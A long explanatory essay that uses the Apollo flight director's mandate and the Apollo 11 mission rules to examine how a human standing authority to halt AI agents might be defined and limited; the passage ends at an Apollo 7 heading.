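# The Apollo flight director's mandate as a model for human authority to halt AI agents

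## The flight director's mandate and the question it raises about AI agents

The Apollo flight director led NASA's ground team during a flight and made its decisions. Apollo took astronauts to the Moon between 1968 and 1972. Its flight directors worked in Mission Control, a room in Houston where engineers followed the spacecraft by radio and helped the crew deal with faults. Gene Kranz directed the Apollo 11 landing and led the ground team on Apollo 13, on which an oxygen tank exploded two days after launch. In a conference talk reported by EHS Today, a trade magazine on workplace safety, he described the job: "To take any actions necessary to ensure crew safety and mission success."

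Few jobs come with a mandate that wide. It has an obvious appeal for anyone who runs AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools with little or no step-by-step approval. These systems can do damage quickly, so somebody has to be able to stop them. Whether Kranz's sentence would work as the wording of that power depends largely on the conditions around it in Houston.

### Who did what in Mission Control

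An early fact sheet, *Mission Control for Manned Space Flight*, explains why crewed flights needed a ground team. Every flight took the spacecraft close to its design limits, so people on the ground had to monitor it, recommend action and sometimes command it directly. By far their largest task was to work out, in near real time, what to do when something went wrong, such as changing the mission, operating the spacecraft differently or bringing it back early.

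Flight controllers did this, each with a specialty. Kranz and Covington's *Flight Control in the Apollo Program* describes how NASA divided the work. One controller in the main room watched the spacecraft's electrical, environmental and communications systems, and another watched guidance, control and propulsion. Both drew on a support room with a specialist for each system, while a separate team followed the trajectory and the onboard computers. In the earlier Mercury and Gemini programmes, teams at remote tracking stations had made some decisions semi-independently. By Apollo, two data lines of 2.4 kilobits per second ran from each remote site to Houston, so NASA could bring flight control into one place. Most of the controllers on the Apollo 11 landing were 26 or 27, as Kranz recalled in KPRC 2's *Gene Kranz*, a television interview for the landing's fiftieth anniversary.

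Christopher Kraft created the post of flight director for Project Mercury, NASA's first crewed programme, after telling his superior that someone needed to be in charge of a flight while it was going on. The director coordinated the controllers, heard their judgements and decided. During the Apollo 11 descent, for example, computer alarms began about five minutes after the engine lit, as the engineer responsible for the lunar module's software recalls in *This Is Mission Control*. Steve Bales, a 27-year-old controller, had to judge whether the landing could continue, and Kranz, the flight director, pressed him for an answer. Bales called "Go" and Kranz accepted the call. Kranz made the decision, but he relied on Bales and the specialists behind him for their knowledge of the computer.

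Apollo also had a mission director, who represented NASA's programme management and held some powers that the flight director lacked, such as calling off a launch. The two titles are easy to confuse, but they carried different powers, so Apollo did not put everything in one person's hands.

All of these people worked from mission rules, which Keyser (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, defines as agreements on what to do when a flight departs from its plan. The parties included NASA management, the crew, the operations staff and the contractors who built the vehicles. Kranz, who wrote the one-sentence job description, had spent years writing these much longer rules, starting almost as soon as he arrived. Kranz (2000), in *Failure Is Not an Option*, recalls that Kraft sent him to Cape Canaveral after two weeks in the job with instructions to write a countdown and then "write some mission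 rules". No books on the methods of spaceflight existed, so he and his colleagues made up the rules as they went along.

### The spoken mandate and the written one

Kranz has stated the mandate more than once, in slightly different words. He told KPRC 2 in 2019 that the flight directors' job was "to take any actions necessary for crew safety and mission success", and added, "There is no equivocation." In Awesome Stories' *Apollo 13 Gene Kranz at Mission Control*, he says the flight director "may take" such actions and finishes with "That's it." He also calls flight directors the highest authority on a mission. All the versions traced so far come from talks and interviews he gave decades after the flights, not from Apollo documents. They are good evidence of how Kranz understood the job in retrospect, but weaker evidence of the terms on which he held it, since a speaker summarizing an old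 job for a general audience has no reason to include the conditions.

The written terms appear in NASA's *Apollo 11 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969), which the Flight Control Division prepared and Kraft, by then director of flight operations, approved. Under rule 1-6 of Part II, the flight director may, "after analysis of the flight", decide on "any necessary action required for the successful completion of the mission". (Part I is numbered separately, and its rule 1-6 concerns holds in the countdown.) Kranz knew this wording well. He and Covington reproduce it almost word for word in their account of Apollo flight control, including the phrase about analysis, which the later sentence omits.

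Under the written rule, the director looks at the state of the flight before he acts. The rule doesn't specify how closely he must look, and some situations allowed very little time for it. Keyser notes that controllers sometimes had no time to review possible actions, "only time to respond". After the Apollo 11 touchdown, Kranz's team had two minutes to make its first decision on whether the crew should stay on the surface. Analysis in that time can hardly have meant more than asking the controllers and comparing their answers with rules that everyone had already rehearsed. Kraft, then still a flight director, put a similar caution more bluntly in Time's 1965 profile *Science*: "If you don't know what to do, don't do anything."

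Kranz's sentence omits the written rule's requirement of analysis, so a director who acted on a hunch and happened to be right would satisfy the sentence but breach the rule. One could argue that the sentence still implies analysis, because it permits only "necessary" actions and nobody can tell what is necessary without some analysis. This objection has some merit, but an explicit requirement is easier to check. A reviewer can ask which controllers the director consulted and what data he had, whereas people can argue indefinitely, usually with hindsight, about whether an action was necessary.

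The two texts also state different aims. Rule 1-6 mentions only the successful completion of the mission. A separate rule in Part I places crew safety above the mission's objectives, and Kranz and Covington likewise write that it "overrides all else". Kranz's later sentence joins the two aims with "and" without ranking them. This usually makes no difference, because a healthy spacecraft serves both, but it matters when a damaged spacecraft might still be able to land. Read alone, the sentence would let the director weigh the landing against the crew's safety as he saw fit, which the rulebook did not allow.

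The pairing is older than Kranz's talks. *Mission Control for Manned Space Flight* gives the astronaut's safety and the successful completion of the mission as the "fundamental aims" of the flight-control crew. The fact sheet presents these aims as the purpose of the whole team and does not derive anyone's powers from them. Kranz's sentence probably takes its aims from the team's purpose and its breadth from rule 1-6.

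On its own, rule 1-6 is an odd basis for stopping a mission, since a director who ends a mission early has not completed it. Other rules gave the authority to abandon a launch. Kranz's sentence does cover stopping, because it includes crew safety. Anyone using the mandate as a model for a power to stop something would therefore naturally choose his spoken version, but that version lacks both the analysis condition and the ranking of aims.

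### What a standing authority over AI agents would be

*Operating Model*, a set of slides subtitled "Mission Control for AI", contrasts agents with earlier AI systems that only predict. A person decides what to do with a prediction, whereas an agent acts itself, through tools and automated workflows and by delegating work to other systems. It does more, works faster and affects more of an organisation. The slides conclude that an organisation must therefore decide what may run unattended and how to stop it.

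Suppose a company assigns an AI agent to remove duplicate customer records over a weekend. The agent can log in to the database, send email, and delete records without a person approving each one. Late on Saturday, the engineer on call sees that it has deleted ten times as many records as anyone expected. The agent may have misunderstood what counts as a duplicate, or the database may have held more duplicates than the company knew.

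A standing authority is a power granted in advance that its holder may use without asking permission each time. With one, the engineer can halt the agent now and explain on Monday, instead of telephoning managers while the deletions continue. The Apollo experience gives a reason to settle this beforehand. Keyser warns that inaction caused by undefined responsibility or authority can be "just as disastrous as the wrong action". He wanted both the holder of the authority and the action decided before the flight wherever possible.

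To halt the agent, the engineer might slow it down, pause it, isolate it by cutting off its access to the database and email, or shut it down completely. A pause keeps the agent's work in place for inspection, but a sudden shutdown could leave the records half merged.

A standing authority can be very broad and still be limited in who holds it, when it applies and what it is for. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which collects the rules of US federal agencies, gave the commander of the Space Shuttle "absolute authority" to take whatever action the commander judged necessary, but only during the flight phases of a Shuttle mission and only for a list of purposes that begins with order and discipline.

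If the engineer had an adapted version of Kranz's sentence instead of a rule, she could take any actions necessary to ensure safety and the success of the task. She could certainly stop the agent, but it is less clear whose safety would replace the crew's: that of the customers whose records are disappearing, the company, or people outside it whom the agent has emailed. It is also unclear whether "any actions" would let her take the whole database offline, which might hurt more customers than the agent has, or restart the agent twenty minutes later because the deletions now look reasonable to her. And if the agent runs on another firm's servers, a sentence in her job description would give her no control over them.

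### One sentence or a whole institution

Whether a single open-ended sentence could authorise a person to stop software agents depends heavily on whether Apollo had limits that the sentence omits. The absence of those limits causes all the difficulties in the engineer's case. Kranz may have left them out because his colleagues had already written them down elsewhere, in which case anyone who copies the sentence alone has copied the least informative part of the arrangement. Or Apollo may have relied on the judgement of a trusted person with very few formal limits. In that case, an AI operator might reasonably hope to manage with a short mandate and a careful choice of who holds it.

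There is some evidence for each reading. Kranz's emphasis ("no equivocation", "That's it") supports the second, as does rule 1-6, which is broad even as written. The first is supported by how much the Apollo teams had decided in advance. Keyser estimates that they had already analysed the fault and documented a response for about 80 percent of in-flight problems. The director's open-ended discretion mattered most for the remaining fifth, and even there, by Keyser's account, controllers used the same kind of reasoning that had produced the rules. In NASA's *Call Sign* (2024), a podcast interview, Kranz himself describes mission rules as "how we control most of the risks of spaceflight", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one sentence was what controlled them.

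"Mission control" has become a common label for running AI agents, but *Operating Model* does not include the flight director's open-ended mandate. Its slides recommend the kind of structure that surrounds a flight director: assigned roles, explicit decisions about what the system may do without approval, written plans for failure, and drills. They treat "pause when unsure" as a proper action and recommend that human overrides have time limits, audit trails and a way to undo the agent's changes. The comparison tests Kranz's clause as a rule for agents, which no established school of thought appears to propose.

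Kranz and Covington come closest to making a case for borrowing from Apollo. They argue that the principles of flight control apply well beyond spaceflight, provided that people in the new field can picture the malfunctions, write down the solutions and rehearse them. They recommend this preparation to other fields but make no such claim for the director's mandate. *Operating Model* is more sceptical, and asserts that an organisation which directly imports another's decision-making machinery will tend to reject it. The slides illustrate the point by contrasting Amazon with the University of Cambridge but cite no supporting study, so it deserves only modest weight. Still, Kranz and Covington's conditions are demanding for the engineer with the vanishing records, because someone would have had to imagine that particular failure before Saturday night, decide what she should do about it and let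 her practise.

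## The limits written around the mandate in the Apollo 11 rules

Apollo had limits that Kranz's sentence omits, and NASA wrote many of them into the same rulebook that gave the flight director broad discretion. NASA's *Final Flight Mission Rules, Apollo 11* (1969), as revised thirteen days before launch, specify fairly precisely who could act, from what moment and on what evidence, but contain much less about what had to happen afterward.

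Part I of the rulebook consists of general guidelines from NASA headquarters. Part II contains the flight rules and opens with some general ones, including rule 1-6 on the flight director's discretion. Because the two numberings overlap, a single number here (rule 5) refers to a rule in Part I, and a hyphenated number (rule 1-5) refers to a rule in Part II.

### Areas of responsibility

Rule 5 is worded almost as broadly as Kranz's sentence, allowing officials to "take or recommend any action required for optimum conduct of the mission". But NASA gave this permission to five people, each only within his own area of responsibility: the command pilot (the astronaut in command), the launch director in Florida, the flight director, the mission director and a Defense Department manager who ran the military support. Senior flight jobs were apparently often described this broadly, so we can learn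 little about the flight director's authority from the wording until we know where his area began and ended.

The flight director held full authority only from the moment the rocket cleared the launch tower until splashdown eight days later. Before liftoff, the director of launch operations dealt with emergencies at the launch site. From liftoff until the rocket cleared the tower, the launch director and the flight director shared responsibility for asking the crew to abort. This period lasted about ten seconds, according to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities. The launch operations manager then said "clear tower" on the line to Houston, and under rule 21 "complete ground control" of the vehicle passed to the flight director. After splashdown, the Defense Department's manager took charge of the recovery. Even during the flight, the flight director's authority was complete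 only on the ground, because the crew kept powers of their own.

Under Rule 10, only the mission director could "scrub" the mission, which meant postponing the launch. He also had the primary authority to downgrade a mandatory item, meaning equipment that NASA considered essential to the mission's main purpose, including the crew's safety. If such an item failed and the ground team couldn't fix it in time, he could still launch after consulting the operations and programme managers. The flight director could recommend either course, and he was one of nine officials who could request a hold, an interruption of the countdown. But he could not call off the day's launch himself or decide alone to fly without a mandatory item.

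### Stopping a launch from the ground

After liftoff, stopping the flight meant aborting, or separating the spacecraft from the rocket before it reached orbit. Under rule 1-67, only the crew or an automatic emergency detection system could start an abort. The flight director, despite his authority to "take any actions necessary," could only request one. The ground sent the request by lighting a lamp on the command pilot's panel and saying "abort" over the radio.

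According to *Moonport*, this arrangement came out of an argument over who should command an abort before the rocket cleared the tower. Officials at the launch centre thought their launch operations director was best placed to do it. The astronauts objected that he might abort at a bad moment for them or for the spacecraft, and they won. The launch director could light the lamp, and the crew decided whether to fire the escape system.

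Three consoles in Mission Control could send the request (rule 22), each on different grounds. The flight director would send it for spacecraft faults. The flight dynamics officer, who followed the trajectory, would send it if the vehicle left its safe flight envelope, and the booster systems engineer would send it for urgent faults in the rocket. The rules did not require the last two to get the flight director's consent first, probably because an engineer watching a failing rocket might have had no time to explain what he saw.

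In Florida, the launch director shared the responsibility for requesting an abort in the first seconds of flight, but under rule 1-72 the launch operations manager was the only person there who could send the signal. This matters to anyone designing a power to stop something, because an official can be responsible for a stop and still depend on a colleague to carry it out.

| Kind of stop | What it did | Who held it |
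|---|---|---|
| Hold | Interrupted the countdown | Nine officials could request one |
| Scrub | Postponed the launch | The mission director |
| Abort request | Lit a lamp in front of the command pilot | Three controllers in Houston; the launch operations manager until the rocket cleared the tower |
| Abort | Separated the spacecraft from the rocket before orbit | The crew or the automatic detection system |
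| Shutdown and destruction | Cut the rocket's engines, then broke it up | The range safety officer |

Ending a flight that had already reached orbit was called "early mission termination". The general rules do not assign it to anyone, but the specific rules list many conditions for it. The flight director would presumably have ordered it under his complete ground control, using rule 1-6 for unforeseen cases. This is the closest Apollo counterpart to halting an AI agent already at work, and it is also where the rules depended most on his general discretion.

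NASA set a less conspicuous limit in rule 1-12, which barred radio commands to the spacecraft or the rocket during launch unless a specific rule required them. A flight director who devised his own remote fix for a fault would have had to wait until orbit to try it.

### Evidence

Under rule 15, the ground was to base an abort request on two independent indications of the failure, where possible. A single broken sensor should not end a mission, and an unnecessary abort was itself dangerous. Under rule 2-2, NASA preferred to let a troubled spacecraft reach orbit and come down in the west Atlantic rather than abort during launch, if the crew was well, no fault threatened their safety, and the spacecraft had enough supplies for one revolution and the descent.

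The crew would also normally act on two cues, and rule 1-66 counted the lamp and the spoken word "abort" as two, though both came from the ground. If the crew had no warning of their own, the second cue protected them against a faulty lamp by confirming that Houston meant the request, but it added no evidence that anything was wrong with the rocket. The controllers had to make the independent check on the failure themselves.

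The proof controllers needed also depended on the time left. Until one minute before launch, they had to confirm that a mandatory item had failed before requesting a hold or a cutoff (an order to stop the automatic launch sequence). In the last minute, they could request a cutoff without confirming the failure, because they had no time to check. At twenty seconds, most mandatory items lost that status, so their failure no longer called for a stop. From eleven seconds to zero, NASA allowed no manual cutoff. The rulebook gives no reason for this ban, but stopping a rocket by hand while its engines are starting may well be riskier than letting it go.

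Under rule 1-2, if the readings in the spacecraft conflicted with those in Mission Control, the spacecraft's readings prevailed, as long as it had adequate instruments and the cockpit displays were working. The crew and ground still had to verify every malfunction together whenever they could. The rule limited the flight director considerably because almost everything he knew about the spacecraft came from telemetry, the measurements it sent down by radio, and he could not rely on those over a working gauge on board.

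NASA also underlined limits that engineers had not yet confirmed, and it warned in rule 1-8 that the limits were the vehicle's actual ones, with no margin added for delays or instrument errors. Controllers therefore had to remember that when a pressure read just inside its limit, the true pressure might already be outside it.

### The crew's powers, priorities and the duty to inform

The command pilot could take any action in flight that "he deems essential for crew safety" (rule 23). This power was stronger than the flight director's in one respect, since it depended on the pilot's own opinion and required no prior analysis, but it covered only the crew's safety. If communications failed, rule 25 also made him responsible for the conduct of the mission, though rule 1-15 still required him to stay within the mission rules. NASA also gave the crew a say in some specific decisions. For instance,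 they had the final say on whether to attempt docking with the lunar module in bad lighting or after a mechanical problem, and they decided jointly with the flight director which spacecraft should manoeuvre during the rendezvous in lunar orbit.

Rule 24, which ranked the crew's safety above the mission's objectives, also affected technical decisions. Rule 1-30 allowed the team to exceed the engines' normal limits during a manoeuvre that the crew's safety required, but not during one that only served the flight plan.

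Rule 1-5 may matter most for interpreting the mandate. Where a specific rule differed from a general one, the specific rule applied "in all cases". Rule 1-6, which gave the flight director power to take any necessary action, is itself a general rule, so read literally it applied only when no specific rule covered the situation. But rule 1-6 may instead have been meant to let him depart from a specific rule that turned out to be wrong on the day. NASA's description of the rules does little to settle this, because the same page calls them "guidelines" and calls for controllers to carry out their rulings. The literal reading would also mean that a specific rule could in theory have overridden the priority of crew safety, which is also only a general rule. Nobody can have intended that, since Keyser calls the crew's safety the overriding factor in all decisions. The text leaves the question open,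 and anyone borrowing the mandate would need to settle it.

Rule 7 required the flight director and the director of flight operations to keep the mission director "fully informed" of problems and proposed solutions during the flight. Under rule 4, he also had to be told of any recommendation to change the objectives, the mission rules, the flight plan or anything affecting safety. For most purposes, the flight director did not have to wait for the mission director's answer. This let a superior object without making urgent decisions depend on reaching him first.

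### Who wrote the rules and who could change them

Kraft had overall responsibility for the rules, but according to Keyser they were written in three layers. The Office of Manned Space Flight at headquarters supplied the general rules, while the director of flight operations, the flight director and his staff wrote the flight operations rules. Individual controllers then compiled the specific rules for their own systems. The flight director led the reviews that followed, with the spacecraft programme office, the crew, the safety office and, where necessary, the contractors. He therefore helped to write many of the limits on his own power, but headquarters supplied the ones that ranked the crew first and reserved the decision to scrub for someone else.

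These reviews could force the flight controllers to accept less than they wanted. Keyser recounts that planners found Houston would lose telemetry and tracking of the lunar module between 50,000 and 20,000 feet above the Moon at some landing sites. The controllers considered constant contact mandatory and wanted the crew to hold the spacecraft at an angle that kept its antenna pointing at Earth. The crew thought voice contact was enough, and the programme office refused to alter the hardware because of weight, schedule and cost. The final rule was a compromise in which the crew agreed to turn the spacecraft if they had to, and the controllers settled for enough data to make each decision about continuing the descent.

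NASA kept changing the rules until shortly before the flight. After the 16 April version of *Apollo Flight Mission Rules* (1969), it issued a final edition on 16 May and revisions on 20 June and 3 July. The 3 July revision replaced more than sixty pages, and the new ones were printed on coloured paper so that nobody would miss them.

Appendix C of the NASA rulebook sets out how to make a change. Any person or organisation with something useful to contribute could propose one, on a typed form with a space for the rationale. The assistant flight director checked the form and collected agreement or objections from the people concerned, and the flight director then approved or rejected it. If he rejected it, the proposer got a copy back and the assistant kept another for reference. (The appendix still bears the numbers of an earlier rocket and spacecraft, so NASA had evidently used the procedure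 before.)

On its own, Appendix C would have let the flight director rewrite the limits on himself, but Rule 3 prevented this late in the preparations. After either of two major prelaunch tests, the countdown demonstration or the flight readiness test, the mission director had to approve any change that affected safety, the test objectives, departures from the planned mission or launch constraints. He could approve changes orally if time was short. NASA thus made the rules harder to change closer to launch, when the pressure to bend them was probably greatest.

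### What the rules left out

One might expect a grant of power this wide to come with an expiry, a duty to justify each use, a right of appeal and some concern for people outside the programme. Together, the general rules, the flight operations rules in section 2 of Part II and Appendix C include two of these and omit the other two.

Under rule 1, the rules for a lunar landing applied until NASA had released the crew, the flight hardware and the lunar samples. They therefore outlasted the flight by some weeks, because NASA (1969), in its report on the mission plan, expected to quarantine the samples for 50 to 80 days. The April version had no such end point, so NASA added it during the revisions. But no general rule put a time limit on a single use of the power. If the flight director took some unusual measure under rule 1-6, for example, nobody had to renew it after an hour to keep it in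 force.

The range safety officer's power to destroy the rocket in flight had a much firmer end than the flight director's discretion, which ended only with his job. Once the third stage's engine had cut off near orbit, the range safety officer had to disable the explosives on that stage. The hardware enforced this limit, because his command permanently removed power from the receivers, and under rule 1-74 nobody could restore it.

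The flight director did not have to justify each action under rule 1-6, although anyone who proposed a rule change had to state a reason. The flight director had to keep the mission director informed, but could report a problem and its solution without explaining why the solution was necessary. The rules did not require a written account afterwards either.

There was also no appeal procedure for a controller whom the flight director overruled during the flight, or for someone whose proposed change he had rejected. The mission director might have stepped in, since he knew about problems and had his own wide powers under rule 5, but NASA set out no way of asking him to. The command pilot was better placed than any controller because he could simply act if he thought the crew was in danger.

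Several provisions concerned people outside the programme. Rule 28 made the mission director responsible for containing anything exposed to the Moon, including the astronauts, until its release. The April rulebook had only a reserved number in its place. The concern was that lunar material might harm life on Earth, and NASA planned to expose mice, plants, fish and insects to it before releasing the samples. Two weeks before the launch, a committee of several agencies also agreed that the Houston centre's director of medical research and operations could impose a quarantine at any phase of the mission. Another rule covered steering the rocket's spent third stage out of the way with its leftover propellant. The priorities, in order, were to keep it from hitting the spacecraft, the Earth and the Moon.

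The Air Force, which had been responsible for range safety at the Cape since 1950, controlled the strongest protection for outsiders. *Moonport* describes how its safety officer watched a plot of where the rocket would fall if its engines stopped. Lines on the plot marked how far that point could stray without endangering life or property. If the point crossed a line, he sent a signal that cut the engines and armed the explosives, then, after a short delay, a second signal that blew the propellant tanks open. An agreement of January 1963 confirmed the Air Force's authority from liftoff to orbit. Kincade's *Summary of Spacecraft Range Safety Trajectory Analyses for Apollo Missions* records that the Houston centre also had to analyse each mission's trajectories before the flight to get the Air Force's test range to approve the flight plan.

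From March 1962 NASA's Houston centre resisted an Air Force demand for explosives in the Apollo spacecraft itself, citing the risks of a stray signal and of an explosion during docking. According to *Moonport*, the two sides agreed in late 1963 that the spacecraft's contractor would prepare a destruct system after all. The launch centre then argued against it, pointing out how much thrust a 120-pound system would use up, and the Air Force gave way when NASA formally asked for a waiver in September 1964. The dispute was over equipment, and the officer's authority over the rocket did not change.

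The rulebook protected outsiders mostly by assigning that task to someone other than the flight director. Rule 24 required him to put the crew before the mission objectives, but no general rule required him to weigh harm to outsiders when he used his discretion.

### Whether the gaps mattered

There is a good case that NASA had no need to fill these gaps on paper. NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission (AS-506) Post Launch Mission Operation Report No. 1* (1969) dates the launch to 16 July and the recovery to 24 July. A time limit on each use of the power would have achieved little in eight days, with the mission director following events throughout. The flight director, his controllers and the mission director all worked within NASA, so a superior who disliked a decision could question the man who made it or give the next flight to somebody else. Scrutiny after the flight was also routine. The Apollo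 programme director sent the post-launch report to NASA's Administrator on the day of the recovery and promised further technical reports from the centres. One wouldn't expect an appeals procedure in a book whose purpose, by rule 1-1, was to reduce how much controllers had to reason during an emergency.

The Air Force agreements lend this reading some support. When an outside organisation held a power to stop the rocket, it and NASA set out the terms in a formal agreement. Within NASA, where everyone ultimately answered to the same Administrator, officials seem to have felt less need for one.

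This helps explain the gaps, but it is a weak reason to copy them. The post-launch report covers whether the mission met its objectives, and a flight can meet all of them after a poor decision that turned out well by luck. The other safeguards came from Apollo's circumstances, so copying the mandate's wording would not reproduce them. The engineer with the vanishing customer records may be dealing with an agent that has no planned end date and runs on another company's servers. She cannot assume that anyone will review her decision on Monday unless a written rule requires it.

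## How the authority worked in flight and where it failed

When a flight director had to decide in seconds what was necessary, his controllers had usually already spent months on the question. The authority worked well in flight when they had prepared well, data reached Houston and the crew agreed. Some of the best decisions were not to stop. The worst failures came when people had doubts but nobody issued an order in response.

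### Handbooks, rules and rehearsals

Preparation began about two years before the first launch of a new programme. Controllers collected engineering drawings from the manufacturers and redrew them as a handbook of the spacecraft's systems. As Kranz and Covington describe it, each diagram fitted on one page and showed a system's power sources, instruments and switches, and its connections to other systems. The crew and the ground used the same handbook in flight. The controllers learned how the systems worked by redrawing them, and sometimes found weak points in the design. The manufacturer of the command module, which carried the crew to the Moon and back, was used to writing such documents itself. In *Oral History 2 Transcript*, Kranz (1999) recalls demanding that his own team do the work and getting into heavy arguments over it.

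Six to nine months before launch, controllers began work on the detailed mission rules, which they had to agree with the crew and management. Each rule gave a condition, a ruling and any notes, and separate documents recorded the reasoning. One guideline for the lunar landing reflected the fact that aborting became riskier than continuing partway through the descent. If an important system failed in the first five minutes of the powered descent, NASA preferred to abort, because the descent engine still had enough propellant to take the crew back to orbit. After five minutes it no longer did, so NASA preferred to land and take off again two hours later, unless the fault threatened life support or the crew's ability to land and get back to orbit. The two hours gave everyone time to study the fault, and the crew could then fly the normal ascent, which they had practised most.

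Full simulations, which fed invented faults into the real consoles, began two or three months before launch. Keyser reports that they often showed a rule to be unworkable because the controllers lacked the time or the data to apply it. The team kept rewriting and retesting such rules until liftoff. The simulation supervisor sat in on the planning meetings, noted where people had disagreed or had settled something only because it was late, and built faults around those points. During training he outranked the flight director. Kranz puts the team's total practice for the Apollo 11 landing at only about 40 hours.

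Flight directors also learned in rehearsals when not to use their authority. Kranz (1999), in *Oral History 3 Transcript*, describes a launch simulation in which the controller responsible for the trajectory could not decide which kind of abort to call. Kranz could read the same displays, so he called one himself. He meant to bring the spacecraft down in the Atlantic, but because of the time delays it came down in Spain, among mountains higher than the altitude at which the parachutes opened, and the simulated crew died. The mandate presumably allowed Kranz to make the call, but he lacked the specialist's grasp of the trajectory. He says he never again took over a controller's job.

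### The planned 80 percent and the rest

As a result of this work, controllers already had a written response to about 80 percent of in-flight problems, by Keyser's estimate. For most failures, he writes, choosing the response was "essentially automatic".

Keyser's figure includes problems "both large and small", and Keyser gives neither a list nor a method. Kranz and Covington offer the same figure in nearly the same words, so the two accounts probably share a source and do not confirm each other. The count also gives a faulty gauge the same weight as an exploded tank, so it doesn't measure how much of the danger the rules covered.

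The team used judgement for the rest, but followed a set order. According to Keyser, if a fault was catastrophic and left no time, they aborted at once. Otherwise they looked for its source in telemetry, recordings, and data from tests and earlier flights. If they found that a catastrophe was coming, they tried to avoid it by operating the systems differently, and ended the flight if the danger remained. If the danger was less pressing, they weighed the remaining objectives and chose between the planned mission and an alternative, putting the crew's safety first.

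Controllers could draw on more people when they had more time. Those in the main room made the decisions needed within seconds or minutes, staff in the support rooms took problems that could wait a little longer, and within hours a manufacturer might be trying to reproduce the fault in a laboratory. Keyser says the team solved unplanned problems readily, but he considered improvising less desirable than having a rule, because it left little or no time to review and simulate the answer.

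### Apollo 12: getting the data back

Lightning struck Apollo 12 at 36.5 seconds after liftoff on 14 November 1969. It disconnected all three fuel cells, which generated the spacecraft's electricity, from the main circuits and left two batteries to supply power. The voltage fell too low to run the equipment that prepared measurements for transmission, and Houston lost its telemetry. Controllers at first thought the rocket's exhaust was blocking the signal, but dropped that idea when the crew reported warning lights. At 52 seconds the crew also reported losing the platform, which provided the reference for steering.

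The signal returned at 60 seconds, but without most of the electrical readings. John Aaron, the controller for the electrical system, asked the crew to switch to the backup signal equipment. By Kranz's account, the recommendation was new to Gerry Griffin, the flight director, to the astronaut who relayed it, and to the crew. The crew made the switch at 98 seconds, and all the telemetry came back. Aaron could now see what had happened to the fuel cells and asked the crew to reset them. Two came back on at 144 seconds and the third at 171.

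Griffin could have requested an abort at any point in this period. His crew was reporting several failures at once, and he had very little data of his own. But the rocket was flying normally throughout, and an abort would have ended a working launch on a guess about the cause. He relied on Aaron, whose advice he could not check in the time available. Kranz and Covington credit the recovery to planning and training rather than luck. They ran the organisation they are praising, but the timeline supports their main point, since the critical step was a request for better data by someone who knew which switch would provide it.

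Griffin then had to decide whether a spacecraft struck by lightning should go on to the Moon. Kraft, by then his superior, told him, "We don't have to go to the Moon today, young man." Kraft's deputy promised to support any trajectory controller who lacked confidence in the spacecraft. After further checks, Griffin sent the crew on. Kranz thinks his superiors had removed the political pressure and left the team with only the technical question. This may be the most useful part of the story for anyone designing a power to halt something, because a person who expects to be punished for stopping will probably hesitate to stop.

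### Apollo 11: a wrong answer in rehearsal

Kranz's team learned how to respond to the Apollo 11 computer alarms from a mistake in training. On what should have been the last day of training, Richard Koos, the simulation supervisor, gave them a series of alarms that their rules did not cover. Steve Bales called an abort, and Kranz thought he was right. Koos told them afterwards that they should have checked whether guidance, navigation and the control jets were still working, and considered aborting only if they found something else wrong. The team told him he was "full of baloney". Kranz still had Bales study the alarms, and Bales phoned that evening to say that Koos was right. The team rehearsed the alarms again the next day.

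In the real descent, the alarms meant the computer had more work than it could finish and was doing the most important jobs first. If the alarms continued for too long, the computer might stop and wait for instructions, which would force an abort unless the crew was already very close to the surface. Kranz remembers a few seconds of silence after the first alarm. Bales then asked a specialist in his support room whether he saw any problem, and quickly gave the "go" to continue. The alarms came and went for much of the descent. Bales suspected one of the crew's displays was adding to the load, so Houston offered to read the altitude to them.

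Kranz had more discretion over how much data he needed to continue. Managers had wanted a numerical minimum because they feared a crash that nobody could explain. Kranz says he fought this and wrote a rule that left the decision to the flight director. The version of the telemetry rule that Keyser prints, dated 16 May, is much stricter and requires an abort if telemetry fails before the last part of the approach. Both accounts may be correct, because Kranz remembers the argument continuing until very close to the flight, and NASA revised the rulebook twice after 16 May.

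On landing day, contact with the lunar module kept dropping out. Kranz delayed the decision to start the descent by about 40 seconds, then told his controllers to judge by their last good data, which might have been 30 seconds old. A fixed minimum could easily have made him call off the attempt, leaving only one more opportunity to land. He admits that this rule bothered him more than any other because it was "a pure judgment call".

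Fuel was the last problem. A sensor showed when the tank held enough for two minutes of hovering, and from then on a controller estimated the remainder by eye from a trace of Neil Armstrong's throttle. When the count reached 30 seconds, Kranz decided not to call an abort, whatever happened next. Armstrong was close to the ground and could see it, so Kranz let him try to land. Kranz put the time left on the count at touchdown at about 15 seconds in one interview and 17 in the other, while Kraft, in *This Is Mission Control*, gives 45 seconds. The team had biased its estimate by ten seconds for safety, which may explain part of the difference.

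### Apollo 13: choosing how to stop

On Apollo 13, Kranz soon had to give up the landing, but he still had to choose how to bring the crew home. An oxygen tank exploded nearly 56 hours into the flight, and he first suspected an electrical fault in an antenna that had caused trouble earlier in the shift. He says in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ground* (2006) that it took almost 25 minutes to work out that there had been an explosion.

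During that time, Seymour Liebergot, the controller for the electrical system, recommended shutting down two of the three fuel cells to try to stop a leak. Losing those cells would rule out the landing, so Kranz questioned him repeatedly before agreeing. The crew was also reluctant and agreed only after discussing it with Houston for several minutes.

Kranz then had to choose between two routes, and he could not reverse the decision. For the next two hours, the crew could still discard the lunar module and use the main engine to return around the near side of the Moon, which would get them home in about 32 hours. The other route went all the way around the Moon and would take about five days, but they had electrical power for only two days. The trajectory specialists feared the quick return because it was so late to compute one, while the systems specialists wanted the crew back as soon as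 possible.

Kranz chose the long route and says he had only a "gut feeling" to go on, which Glynn Lunney, the next flight director on duty, shared. This probably understates his reasoning. Nobody knew what had exploded or whether it had damaged the main engine. The quick route depended on that engine and meant giving up the lunar module, the crew's only other spacecraft. The long route kept the module as a lifeboat and gave controllers time to find ways of stretching the power. Kranz told the crew that he had little time to explain, and they accepted his decision.

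Lunney's team took over with about 15 minutes left on the last fuel cell. In that time they had to get the lunar module running and transfer the navigation data to its computer, using pencil, paper and slide rules. They could start from checklists for saving the lunar module's electricity, which controllers had written after a simulation supervisor asked during Apollo 9 training why they had left it fully powered in an emergency. The crew came down less than four miles from the recovery ship. We can't know whether the quick return would have failed, but Kranz's choice is a good example of a halt in which the fastest option was not obviously the safest.

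### Apollo 7: when the crew refused

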